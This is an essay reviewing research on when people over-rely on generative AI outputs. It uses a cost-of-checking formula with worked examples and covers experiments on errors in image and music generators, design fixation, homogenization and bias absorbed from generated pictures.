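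At a 2% error rate, she has good reason to accept every reply unchecked, including the wrong ones. Her overreliance rate is then 100%, but errors cost her only $1 per reply on average. Checking every reply would cost her an average of $2.70 per reply, $2.50 for the checking and $0.20 for the errors she missed. Nave makes a similar point about his own findings in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), saying that it makes sense to surrender to an AI when it is right, as it often is. But users seldom know p for the output in front of them.

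The formula also explains some carelessness in experiments. Participants who aren't paid for correct answers lose nothing by accepting wrong ones, so even an easy check may not seem worth making. At work, someone else may bear the loss. If a consultant bears only $5 of a $50 loss and his client bears the rest, a check at a 10% error rate is worth $0.40 to him. He will skip it because it takes $2.50 of his time, even though it would save him and his client a combined $4.00.

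Designers can change several of these quantities. If the chatbot showed the relevant line of the shop's returns policy next to each reply, a check might take one minute and cost $0.50, which would be worthwhile even at a 2% error rate. Signs of uncertainty affect p instead. If all the errors fell within a tenth of the replies and the interface marked that tenth, one in five marked replies would be wrong. Checking a marked reply would save $8.00 on average, and the owner could leave the rest unchecked.

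Checking can also do harm, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the owner wrongly rejects 5% of correct replies, and rewriting each one costs her $20. At a 10% error rate, these false alarms cost an average of $0.90 per check, so the saving falls from $4.00 to $3.10 and checking still pays. If she wrongly rejected 15% of correct replies, the false alarms would cost $2.70 per check and checking would no longer pay.

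### Mazes with easy and hard checks

People may weigh the effort of checking an AI's output against the reward, even if they don't calculate either explicitly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They suspected that explanations had mostly failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because they saved people too little work. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

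In one experiment, people had to find which of four exits was the correct way out of a maze, with an AI that suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Checking a highlighted path is much easier than solving a large maze, so the path should help most when the maze is hard.

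The first study's results mostly fit this prediction. People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy mazes, which people could solve at a glance, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected it to help in medium mazes but found no such effect.

The next two studies changed how easy the explanation was to check. In one, participants read the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right, down") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people with the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. In the other, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true rate may be above zero, but the result suggests that people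 reject a wrong answer when they can see the mistake without effort.

In the fourth study, the same people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned $0.50 than when it earned $0.01, much as the formula predicts for a larger L.

The last study measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. After each choice, the computer adjusted the lower payment toward the amount at which the participant would find the two options equally good. Participants gave up more credits when the explanation saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

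Together the studies are good evidence that overreliance depends on how much effort checking takes, but it is less clear how far this extends to generative AI. The maze explanations were ideal for checking because each wrong one contained a visible error, and Vasconcelos and colleagues say that open-ended tasks remain untested. A chatbot can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a correct one, and such an explanation may make the error harder to notice.

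### Judging how often a tool fails

A user who skips checks because she thinks the chance of an error is 2% will do badly if it is really 20%. Anthis and colleagues had 577 people watch a tool fail at one, three or five of ten diagrams and then bid for a turn with it. A successful turn paid $0.50.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, a drop of only 6 cents. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate she had just seen should have valued a turn at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents.

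The low bids after one error look like underreliance, since people would have refused to pay 30 cents for a tool that worked nine times out of ten. Doubts about their own prompts or a dislike of risk may also have lowered the bids. But if these had lowered every bid by the same proportion, the bid after five errors should have been about 15 cents, not 21. Participants may have given more weight to what they already believed about AI than to the ten diagrams, which would be reasonable with so few examples.

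Anthis and colleagues had also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones. If a person can't draw three boxes in a row, few people would trust them with a complicated chart. But a generative AI model may summarize a huge document and still miscount the letters in a word. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A later look at the data suggested that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did mind easy errors more, since they bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

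The experiment made failures obvious by showing participants each failed diagram next to the sketch it should have matched, and then a summary of the error rate. In ordinary use, an error lowers users' trust only if they notice it. Users who never check may see no errors and conclude that the tool makes none, which gives them even less reason to check. They may also judge the tool by how it communicates. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fluent language, an air of authority and a humanlike manner raised trust in chatbots, regardless of their accuracy.

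Visible errors can also make people too cautious. Anthis and colleagues describe earlier research on "algorithm aversion", in which people stopped using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes and judged them more harshly than they judged human advisers. The programmer who deletes a good fix because of last week's bad one reacts similarly. The person who never checks may be underestimating p, while the programmer may be overestimating it.

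### Confidence, trust and expertise

People also compare the tool with themselves. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, and let them ask a generative AI system for advice. People asked for it on 81% of the events. They were more likely to ask, and copied more of the advice, if they had little confidence in their own planning or a lot of confidence in the AI.

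The researchers had deleted one important step from each piece of advice. Only 15% of the plans by people who took the advice included the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who declined it. Yet the plans written with advice were about twice as complete overall, covering 55% of the steps in a model answer instead of 27%. Taking the advice was probably a good bargain for most people, even though they failed to notice the gap. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because less confident planners asked for advice more often and might have forgotten the step anyway.)

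How confident people had felt beforehand had no clear connection with whether they spotted the problem and included the missing step. In a second experiment, 300 people were randomly assigned to get advice or not, and those who got it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. A user may therefore feel more capable after using a chatbot without having learned anything that would help her catch its next error.

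Trust in AI predicted mistakes more consistently. In both of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more trust consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so it may partly be a result of their experience with the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation with a chatbot that steered them toward certain choices. People who trusted AI more followed the steering more often, but the correlation was weak (0.22), so trust accounted for about 5% of the variation in how often people followed it.

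Shaw and Nave also gave people a two-minute reasoning test and asked how much they enjoy hard thinking. Across the three experiments, people who scored higher on either measure were less likely to end up with the chatbot's wrong answer. In the second experiment on its own, neither measure was linked to following advice. None of the experiments compared professionals with beginners, so they did not test the effect of knowing a subject well, which is different from general ability.

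An expert should find more errors (a higher d in the formula) and find them faster (a lower c). Suppose a tool is wrong 5% of the time and each missed error loses $50. If an expert finds 95% of errors, a check saves about $2.38 on average, so it is worth making at a cost of $1. A beginner who finds 30% of errors saves only $0.75 per check, which isn't worth the $5 it costs them. A cheaper or more reliable way to check might change that, but telling the beginner to be more careful won't.

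Expertise is a disadvantage when it makes people too sure of themselves. Colombatto and colleagues cite research in which people who felt confident in their own knowledge were less inclined to take AI advice, even from a reliable system. People without expertise also stick to their own answers, as in the hotel review experiment. People may also do a job themselves when checking the AI's version would take just as long. That can be sensible for someone who does the job well, but someone who does it worse than the tool gets a worse result and saves no time.

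## Why does overreliance seem less of a concern in image and music tools?

Some designers doubt that overreliance matters much in tools that make images or music. Weisz and colleagues encountered this view when they tested a draft of their principles. They asked 18 design practitioners, nearly all user experience designers, to look for examples of each principle in nine commercial tools. Each practitioner chose a tool they already knew and spent about an hour on it, with two practitioners per tool. Four of the tools generated images (DALL-E, DreamStudio, Midjourney and Adobe's Generative Fill), one composed music (AIVA), and four produced text or code.

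Four evaluators rated the principle on trust and reliance "not relevant", and all four had examined an image or music tool. They felt that overreliance was less of a concern in creative applications. But they were a minority of the ten evaluators who had such tools. If the type of tool made no difference, all four would still have come from those ten about 7% of the time, so the pattern could be chance. The ratings also reflect designers' opinions of the principle, which may differ from what users do with a bad picture.

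Weisz and colleagues kept the principle and added examples of risks in creative output, such as poor quality, bias, and pictures that leave out some groups of people. The four designers were still right about some creative work. A picture or song often has no correct version, people notice many flaws immediately, a bad draft is easy to replace, and an accident can turn out well. But people also use image and music tools for work where these conditions don't hold.

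### Many pictures have to be accurate

People ask the same image tools for birthday cards, which have no correct version, and for diagrams of the heart, which do. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used software to group 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Google's Nano Banana image models, so the researchers never looked at an individual image or prompt. Some groups were for fun, such as pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. Others were requests for medical illustrations, chemical structures and floor plans.

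The researchers kept five kinds of use and dropped conversations that were hard to classify, so their figures don't show what share of all generated images needs to be accurate. When the software could identify who wanted a scientific or academic illustration, it was usually a student or an individual researcher. Students may well be least able to spot mistakes in these illustrations.

Music can also be right or wrong for a purpose. In *AI-Assisted Music Production* (Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues, 2025), 17 music producers made music in one-hour sessions with MusicGen, a text-to-audio model. One producer complained that the inaccurate tempo made it difficult to match the output to another track. The same producer asked for a solo marimba and often got other instruments mixed in. Someone who needs a loop at a set tempo is using the generator for optimization, like a programmer who needs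 a working function.

### Errors that look fine

Some errors in generated images, such as a sixth finger, are obvious to anyone, but many are visible only to people who already know what the image should show. *A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Craniofacial Anatomy* describes both kinds. Some generated skulls had skin on the nose, and some arteries grew out of the body into the air like branches, errors that a child would notice. Other images showed muscles attached in the wrong places, which most adults would miss.

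*Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) gives a similar list of errors for scientific figures. One model drew a cell-signaling pathway with garbled labels, such as "MOTOR" for mTOR. The list also includes reversed arrows and arrows that show one molecule activating another when it should inhibit it. Garbled labels give readers a reason to be suspicious, but a wrong arrow can look as neat as a correct one.

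Older image models often made such errors. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education*, Temsah and colleagues generated 110 pictures of normal and malformed hearts with DALL-E 3. They judged 80.8% anatomically wrong or made up, and found incorrect text in 85.2%. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, four of the six generators scored 1.99 or 2.00 for detail and clarity, about the same as the control images. The best generator scored only 0.80 for anatomical accuracy, so a patient could not have detected the errors from how sharp the pictures looked.

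Newer models are much better, but a picture with many parts gives them many chances to fail. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IGenBench*, had ten models make 600 infographics from written descriptions and data. An AI model then checked each infographic against about nine yes-or-no questions. The best generator, Nano Banana Pro, passed 90% of the checks, but only 49% of its infographics passed all of them. If each of nine checks had an independent 90% chance of passing, about 39% of infographics would pass all nine. The real figure was higher, probably because errors cluster in the harder cases. The generators had particular trouble including all the data and drawing it to scale, and a reader who doesn't have the original numbers can't tell that a bar is missing.

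A model that makes attractive images can also get the facts in them wrong. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on prompts that depend on knowledge, such as how a convex lens bends parallel rays of light. Midjourney V7 did well on aesthetics but poorly on facts. Models generally drew the right objects more reliably than the right labels, arrows and relations between objects. Rewriting the prompts to spell out the facts raised the share of fully correct images from 27% to 41%. So only users who know the subject can prevent some of these errors through the prompt and look for the rest in the image.

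A second AI model can do some of the checking. In *KnowVis*, the AI judge found about 80% of the items human annotators had marked as wrong, and two other models found 73% and 69%. But the judge worked from a list of what to look for, with background facts, which somebody had to prepare. Without such a list, AI reviewers may be too generous. The medical review cites a case in which ChatGPT-4o rated generated pictures of eye procedures more favorably than human reviewers did.

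People sometimes prefer an AI-generated version of a diagram to the original. For *SciDiagBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three doctoral students to compare diagrams from published papers with AI-generated versions. Across the 105 pairs on which the students broadly agreed, they preferred the original in 70 and the AI version in 35. Most preferences were slight. The students judged overall quality, so the results don't show how many factual errors they noticed. In their automated scoring, Wang and colleagues scored layout and logical accuracy separately because a judge may miss a factual error in a well-presented diagram.

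These tests show that image models make errors that are hard to see, but they don't measure how often users accept them. The bidding experiment by Anthis and colleagues doesn't measure this either, because the researchers pointed out every failed diagram to participants. *PaperBanana-Interact* (2026), which presents a tool for scientific diagrams, already warns of "visual hallucinations" and tells users not to over-rely on the tool. Its developers plan a license that requires researchers to disclose any generated image they publish.

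Listeners can miss errors too. The producer who wanted a solo marimba wasn't sure whether the samples were in the right key.

### One picture, two purposes

A bad draft usually does little harm if the user can discard it and generate another. Under the earlier rule, a check is worth making when p × d × L > c, and here the loss L is close to zero. However, L depends on how the picture is used afterward.

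Suppose an image generator produces a watercolor cutaway of the human heart with twelve labels, one of them false. A film designer uses it as a mood sketch for a hospital scene. She can see in two seconds whether the colors feel cold enough, which is what she wants to know. The false label doesn't matter for her purpose, so checking the labels would waste her time. Rejecting a sketch with the right mood because of the label would be underreliance.

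A clinic then puts the same picture in a leaflet for patients. The staff don't know about the false label, but they know that the generator gets 98% of labels right. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the twelve labels is wrong is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 21.5%. Suppose reprinting the leaflet to fix an error would cost $1,500. A receptionist who glances at the picture has a 5% chance of finding the error, which saves about $16 on average. A nurse who compares every label with an anatomy atlas has a 95% chance, which saves about $306. If her time costs $20, the clinic should have her check, and printing the picture after only a glance would be a mistake even if the labels were right.

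The film designer and the clinic get the same picture, with the same error, from the same generator. The designer can check everything she needs at a glance, while the clinic can check almost nothing it needs that way.

### Errors outside the picture

Some problems also don't show in a single image, however carefully a user studies it. A hospital might, for example, need pictures of surgeons for its website and use a generator that draws a man 90% of the time. A single picture of a male surgeon contains no error, so someone who approves pictures one at a time can't find the bias (d is zero). Looking at four together would help a little, since all four would show men about 66% of the time with this generator and about 6% of the time with one that drew men and women equally often. To be reasonably sure, the user would have to generate perhaps twenty and look at them together.

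She also has little reason to bother, because the loss falls mostly on the women whom the website leaves out.

Similarly, a listener may love a song that is too close to an existing one and hear nothing wrong, because she can recognize a copied melody only if she knows the original. Of the 17 producers, 15 thought AI music suited background tracks for games, videos and other media, where such a copy could lead to a legal claim. One producer wanted a group of experts to judge how much a generated track takes from existing pieces.

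Whether a musicologist is worth hiring to check a generated track depends on how much a copied melody could cost the user. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the track copies a protected melody, and that a musicologist who charges $500 would find the copy 80% of the time. If a game studio would lose $100,000 over a copy, the musicologist saves it $800 on average, which is more than the fee. The studio's own composer, who might recognize one copied melody in twenty, saves it only $50 on average by listening. A student who would lose $1,000 over a class video saves $8 on average by hiring the musicologist, so she shouldn't. She may reasonably accept the track after one listen, but the studio shouldn't accept the same track that way.

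### Accidents that musicians welcome

When users are exploring ideas, output that misses the request may be better than what they asked for. Of the 17 producers, 16 said they would use the music tool when looking for ideas. Several didn't get what they had in mind but found a use for the output. One edited the samples afterwards and found "a very new direction of experimental music". Another used the output as background instead of as the main part of the track.

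Weisz and colleagues suggest, in their principle on imperfection, that users who are exploring can embrace unexpected results. Dadman, Bremdal and Bergsland (2025), in *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems*, propose judging music generators partly on "Serendipity Support", which would be an odd criterion for a chatbot that answers tax questions. The idea came from one evaluator's trial of eight open-source systems.

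But an accident helps only if the musician hears what is good about it and is free to reject it. Other producers in the same study wanted the song they had imagined and were frustrated when they couldn't edit the output. Ronchini and colleagues report that some had to change their original idea, sometimes completely, to fit what the model produced. They ask whether such a tool expands a musician's choices or steers the musician somewhere unintended.

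Beginners may be less selective than producers. In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), novice music makers often adopted the AI's output without exploring many alternatives, partly because the AI's abilities impressed them. They also used the output as inspiration and discarded some of it. So a beginner may keep an impressive clip that doesn't suit her song, which would be overreliance even though nothing in the clip is incorrect.

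### Decision tasks and creation tasks

Some broader evidence suggests that people work better with AI when creating things than when choosing between answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. It expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the combination did better than either alone.

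| Type of task | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

In decision tasks, people and AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain in creation tasks could be chance, since there were only 34 results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI. A person can supply the idea for a picture and leave the routine details to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made a complete decision and the person then chose between them.

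This gives the four designers only limited support. Creation tasks included writing as well as pictures, so the comparison doesn't separate image tools from text tools. It also measures performance rather than reliance, and people could keep many bad suggestions and still produce something better than they or the AI would alone.

Relative skill may explain part of the difference. People working with an AI outperformed either one alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified 81% of birds in photographs correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI's help, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good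 at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, an illustrator would work well with an image generator because she can draw, and a beginner would benefit less.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, covers only generative AI. It used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), so more capable AI has not removed the loss. The AI was much better than people at decision tasks and about equal to them at creation tasks, which fits the relative-skill explanation. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the job. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory, and they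 don't highlight a difference between decision and creation tasks in how the combination compared with the better of the two. The 2024 difference therefore still needs to be confirmed with current tools.

### Purpose and ease of checking

The danger of overreliance depends more on what someone will do with an output, and how easily they can check it, than on whether the output is text, a picture or a song. Each box below gives one example in words or code and one in pictures or sound.

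| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Only has to suggest ideas | Names for a café; a mood sketch | Research ideas that someone may have published already; character sketches that may leave out some groups |
| Has to meet set criteria | Code with thorough tests; a loop at a set tempo | A summary of a long contract; a labeled diagram of the heart |

The designers' view fits the top left box, where users can see what they need and lose little by being wrong. It fits the bottom right box worst. Users face some risk in the remaining two boxes, but they can reduce it with a quick test in one and a comparison with other work in the other.

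Tucker-Ray and colleagues classified conversations in the Google sample by stage of work. For image tools, the largest group was drafting or producing an image, followed by refining one. Looking for ideas was less common than either. The medium would still be a useful guide if people used image tools almost entirely to look for ideas.

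## What does reliance on image and music generators do to the work?

People who use an image generator for ideas may stick to features of the first picture they see and not think of alternatives. Design researchers call this *design fixation*, and they studied it long before image generators existed. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that Jansson and Smith published in 1991. Some participants saw a design problem with an example solution, and others saw only the problem. Both groups produced about as many designs, but the group that saw the example included more of its features. In a later experiment, seeing an example also made the designs less original.

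To measure fixation, researchers list the features of the example and count how many reappear in a new design:

design fixation score = features repeated from the example ÷ features the example contains

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used a cute robot with 14 features as their example. A sketch that repeats seven of them scores 7 ÷ 14, or 0.5. A sketch of a woman's face that shares only the eyes, mouth and ears scores 3 ÷ 14, or about 0.21, although its maker may not have copied anything, since most faces have those features. A single score is therefore weak evidence of copying. If people who used a tool score higher on average than people who didn't, the tool probably contributed to the difference.

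Copying from examples can also be worthwhile. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes research on online design contests, which found that average quality is higher but originality is much lower when entrants can see the leading entries. That may suit a baker who needs a decent flyer by Friday, but it wouldn't suit a company that wants a logo unlike its competitors'.

### Sketching with Midjourney

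Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues showed an example robot to 60 people with some experience of visual design, then gave them 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. Twenty people worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could generate pictures with Midjourney V4, the default version in May 2023. Two raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted the features copied from the example.

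The results work out to about 3.3 copied features, out of 14, in a typical sketch made without help, 4.6 with Google Images and 4.9 with Midjourney. Midjourney increased copying by about one and a half features per sketch, but image search increased it nearly as much, and the difference between the two tools is too small to conclude much from.

The researchers also measured the number of sketches, their variety and their originality. Raters sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups of similar ones, and each participant's variety score depended on how many groups their sketches covered. Originality was the share of other participants who had drawn nothing in the same group.

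| Compared with no help | Effect of Midjourney | 89% interval | Chance that Midjourney made it worse | Effect of Google Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | +0.32 | 0.11 to 0.55 | about 100% | +0.27 |
| Number of sketches | −0.21 | −0.70 to 0.28 | 76% | −0.49 |
| Variety | −0.29 | −0.75 to 0.16 | 86% | −0.40 |
| Originality | −0.03 | −0.06 to 0.00 | 97% | −0.01 |

(The rows use different statistical scales, so the sizes can't be compared from one row to the next. The model puts an 89% probability on the true effect lying within the interval.)

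The evidence for more copying is strong, but the evidence for fewer and less varied ideas is weak because both intervals include zero. The Midjourney group drew 92 sketches, or 4.6 each, about the same per person as the other two groups combined. After adjusting for sketching time, the researchers found no sign that Midjourney lowered the number of sketches. The loss of originality is probably real but tiny. A typical sketch by someone without help was of a kind that about 8 of the other 59 participants also drew, compared with about 10 for a typical sketch by someone using Midjourney.

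Later accounts, such as Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design*, tend to list all four results together, which makes the case against image generators look stronger than it is.

### Short prompts and copied pictures

Some of the copying came from the prompts. They averaged only 3.5 words, and 44% of them contained a word from the written brief, such as "kind" or "caring". More than half mentioned a robot or a chatbot. One participant tried "intelligent robot", then "caring robot", then "Baymax", the inflatable robot from a Disney film. Of the 468 pictures Midjourney made for the group, 44% showed humanoid robots much like the example. People who were already thinking of the example asked for something similar, and then had more pictures like it to copy.

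Sketches also tended to repeat more of the example's features when the pictures generated just before them repeated more (a correlation of 0.56). This doesn't prove that the pictures caused the copying, because someone who had already decided to draw a robot would probably ask the generator for robots too. But some participants admitted to copying, and one said, "I would just kind of copy it and then tweak it a little bit".

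Other people moved away from the example but then became stuck on Midjourney's pictures, a problem Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call "fixation displacement". One participant entered the prompt "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces, all close to the pictures on the screen. Those sketches would get a low fixation score because they share little with the example robot. To catch this kind of copying, researchers would have to compare each sketch with the generated pictures as well as with the example. Designers may not notice the copying themselves. According to Harvard Design Magazine, they often have no clear moment of realizing that they have decided to accept the AI's first picture.

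Another participant, who did not get stuck on the example, began with prompts such as "dragon", moved on to a robot based on Einstein, and finally drew an abstract design that looked nothing like the example.

### Better results in later experiments

Later experiments found more favorable results for image generators, though they measured different things. In *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people designed social media ads for a research group, once with ChatGPT and its image model DALL-E 3 and once without AI. Each session lasted 25 minutes. Five members of the research group, acting as clients, and 155 online volunteers then rated the 105 eligible ads without knowing which involved AI.

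Both groups of raters found the ads made with AI more creative. On seven-point scales, the estimated effect was 0.81 for the clients and 0.90 for the volunteers. Both groups also found these ads weirder, which the researchers treated as a sign of unconventional design. But they did not expect the ads to work any better, and the estimated effects on usefulness were 0.02 and 0.00. Clients liked the bright colors but complained that some ads were too busy or had text that was hard to read.

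This is compatible with the Midjourney experiment. Fu and colleagues asked for finished ads, which could include the generated pictures, whereas the chatbot avatars were pencil-and-paper sketches. Nobody rated how much the ads resembled each other, so thirty ads could each seem unusual next to ordinary advertising and still share the same colors and the same cute robot.

Other studies also found AI helpful at the idea stage. According to InnovationMap, a Houston news site, nearly all the designers who used a generative tool for brainstorming in one experiment by Hou, Wang and colleagues, from *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, produced more creative graphic designs. *Evaluating the impact of AIGC-Supported design ideation on Designers' cognitive load* (2026) found generative AI most effective when designers were looking for many different ideas. For developing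 an idea further, a selection of existing images was also useful.

*Inkspire* (2025) reviews some of the earlier experiments and calls their results on fixation contradictory. In one, DesignAID, which combines a language model with an image generator to show people a wide range of ideas, inspired people more than search tools did. In another, designers using an image generator that took only text prompts explored little because they weren't good at writing prompts. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how people get from a brief to a picture. A system that suggests many directions should cause less fixation than one that offers only an empty text box.

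### Students and producers making music

Evidence on how reliance affects musicians comes largely from small interview studies. *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* followed a ten-week course in which students with little or no experience of music production made songs in teams. The researchers interviewed nine of the 20 students. One said the team knew too little about music and would "just go with what [AI] gave us". Another said AI's initial output made up "70 or 80 %" of a whole song.

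Other students searched much more thoroughly. One team ran the song generator Suno about 50 times and chose the best melody together. On another team, each member brought 10 to 20 versions to a meeting.

The student who went with what the AI gave the team also rejected many of its lyrics as "really corny". Most people can recognize a corny lyric, but a beginner may not know whether a chord progression is dull or a mix is muddy. AI let the students start making songs immediately, so they largely skipped the stage when musicians usually learn to tell. The same student said that every idea seemed good at first, so the team put them all in and ended up with a cluttered song.

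Working with AI made it easier, in one respect, for students to reject ideas. They were often too polite to criticize a teammate's idea, but they could reject a generator's without worrying about hurting someone's feelings. One student found it "easy to ignore 90% of what it says".

The 17 producers whom Ronchini and colleagues interviewed knew more about music, and some worried that AI would make it more uniform. One wanted developers to train their models on a wide range of styles. Another had found that the model "fell short" on ethnic genres. A third thought musicians should take inspiration from AI and use it to make sounds more easily, but not let it make their music.

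Neither study can show how common these experiences are. The nine students had chosen to be interviewed after a course about making music with AI, and the producers spent only an hour with one model. The producers' comments are also predictions about music in general, which their sessions could not test.

### Good on their own, alike as a set

Fixation narrows one person's ideas, whereas *homogenization* is the growing similarity of work by different people who use the same tool. The survey *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI made individual stories more creative but also more similar to each other. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites several studies with similar results. In some, AI reduced the variety of words and meanings across writers or shifted culturally distinct ways of writing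 toward styles better represented in the model.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) found the same problem in visual design. Seventy-three people, each with a different design problem, used one tool for "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and AI builds it. They produced about a dozen distinct designs, despite explicit instructions to avoid a generic AI look. The study suggests that the cause differs from the one in story writing. Writers read a suggestion and write toward it, whereas these people specified so little that the tool's default styles filled the gaps.

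Each user may still have been right to keep the design. Suppose a generated logo is worth $300 more to a café than a homemade one, minus $40 for every other café in town with a similar logo. If four cafés use the generator, each gains $180, for a total of $720. A fifth café would still gain $140, and it has no reason to count what it costs the others. Cafés keep joining until there are eight, when each gains only $20 and the total has fallen to $160. None of them accepted a bad logo, but together they have lost most of the generator's possible benefit.

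Similar prompts probably make generated images more alike. McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, analyzed more than 3 million image prompts and found that people concentrated on surface appearance and popular subjects, such as fantasy art and Christmas cards. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) suggests that such uniform prompts may be one reason generated images look alike. Handmade Christmas cards would also look somewhat alike, so a fair test has to compare generated cards with handmade ones.

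Music generators can also produce music that sounds alike when the request is unusual. *Bias beyond Borders* (2025) tested two generators, Mureka and Suno, on six regional genres. In five of them, Mureka's music was closer to pop and rock than real recordings of the genre were. Suno's opera and its ghazals, a form of sung poetry, were closer to real pop than to real examples of their own genres. A listener who has never heard a ghazal could easily accept the result as authentic, much as a patient could accept a wrong anatomical drawing.

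Homogenization can make work more alike in expression while its ideas stay varied. In a setting with leaderboards and fast feedback, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that people's submissions became more similar in expression and structure, but not in meaning. The leaderboards may have helped preserve that variety by rewarding people for standing out. The same distinction probably matters for pictures. A hundred posters may have different subjects but the same glossy lighting, which would bother an art director more than a teacher.

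### Bias that people take up from pictures

A generator's bias can affect what people believe as well as what they make. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States are men, of any race.

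The experiment on these images had 100 participants. They repeatedly saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Some then viewed the Stable Diffusion images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group viewed abstract fractal patterns. Everyone then repeated the task.

| Share of choices that were White men | Before | After |
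|---|---|---|
| Viewed generated managers | 32.36% | 38.20% |
| Viewed fractals | 28.42% | 27.28% |

The generated images shifted choices toward White men by about seven percentage points compared with the fractals, and a follow-up experiment had similar results. Participants had not asked for the images or used them for anything, so the effect doesn't depend on anyone relying on a generator. A designer who puts such images on a website may pass the bias on to visitors who never use an image generator.

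Glickman and Sharot measured choices right after people had seen the pictures, so they don't know how long the change lasts. It's also unclear whether it matters that AI made the pictures, because the comparison was with fractals. Ordinary stock photos with 85% White men might have had the same effect.

People may not notice such influence. In another of the experiments, participants estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, and then an algorithm gave its own estimate. One algorithm always guessed too high, and participants' estimates gradually rose, even though they made each one before seeing the algorithm's. An accurate algorithm made participants' estimates more accurate. Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but the two had influenced them equally. By the same logic, generated pictures with a realistic mix of people might correct a false belief,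 although the researchers did not test this with images.

### Confidence that an output is original

People can feel that they have made something original when they haven't. The 73 people in *One Tool, One Taste?* reported a strong sense of authorship and high satisfaction, although their designs fell into about a dozen types. Each person saw only their own design, so they had little chance to notice how similar the designs were.

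*The Prompt Artists* (2023) studied prolific users of image generators who highly valued unique pictures. Some searched online for similar images before treating a picture as new. Others read architecture blogs to find unusual words for their prompts, which should make their pictures less likely to resemble existing ones.

A search can lower the risk of an accidental copy but not remove it. Suppose 5% of a generator's logos are too close to an existing one, and an image search catches 70% of those. If the search finds no match for a logo, the chance that it is too close falls from 5% to about 1.6%. As with a copied melody, whether to pay for a more thorough search depends on how much a copy would cost the user.

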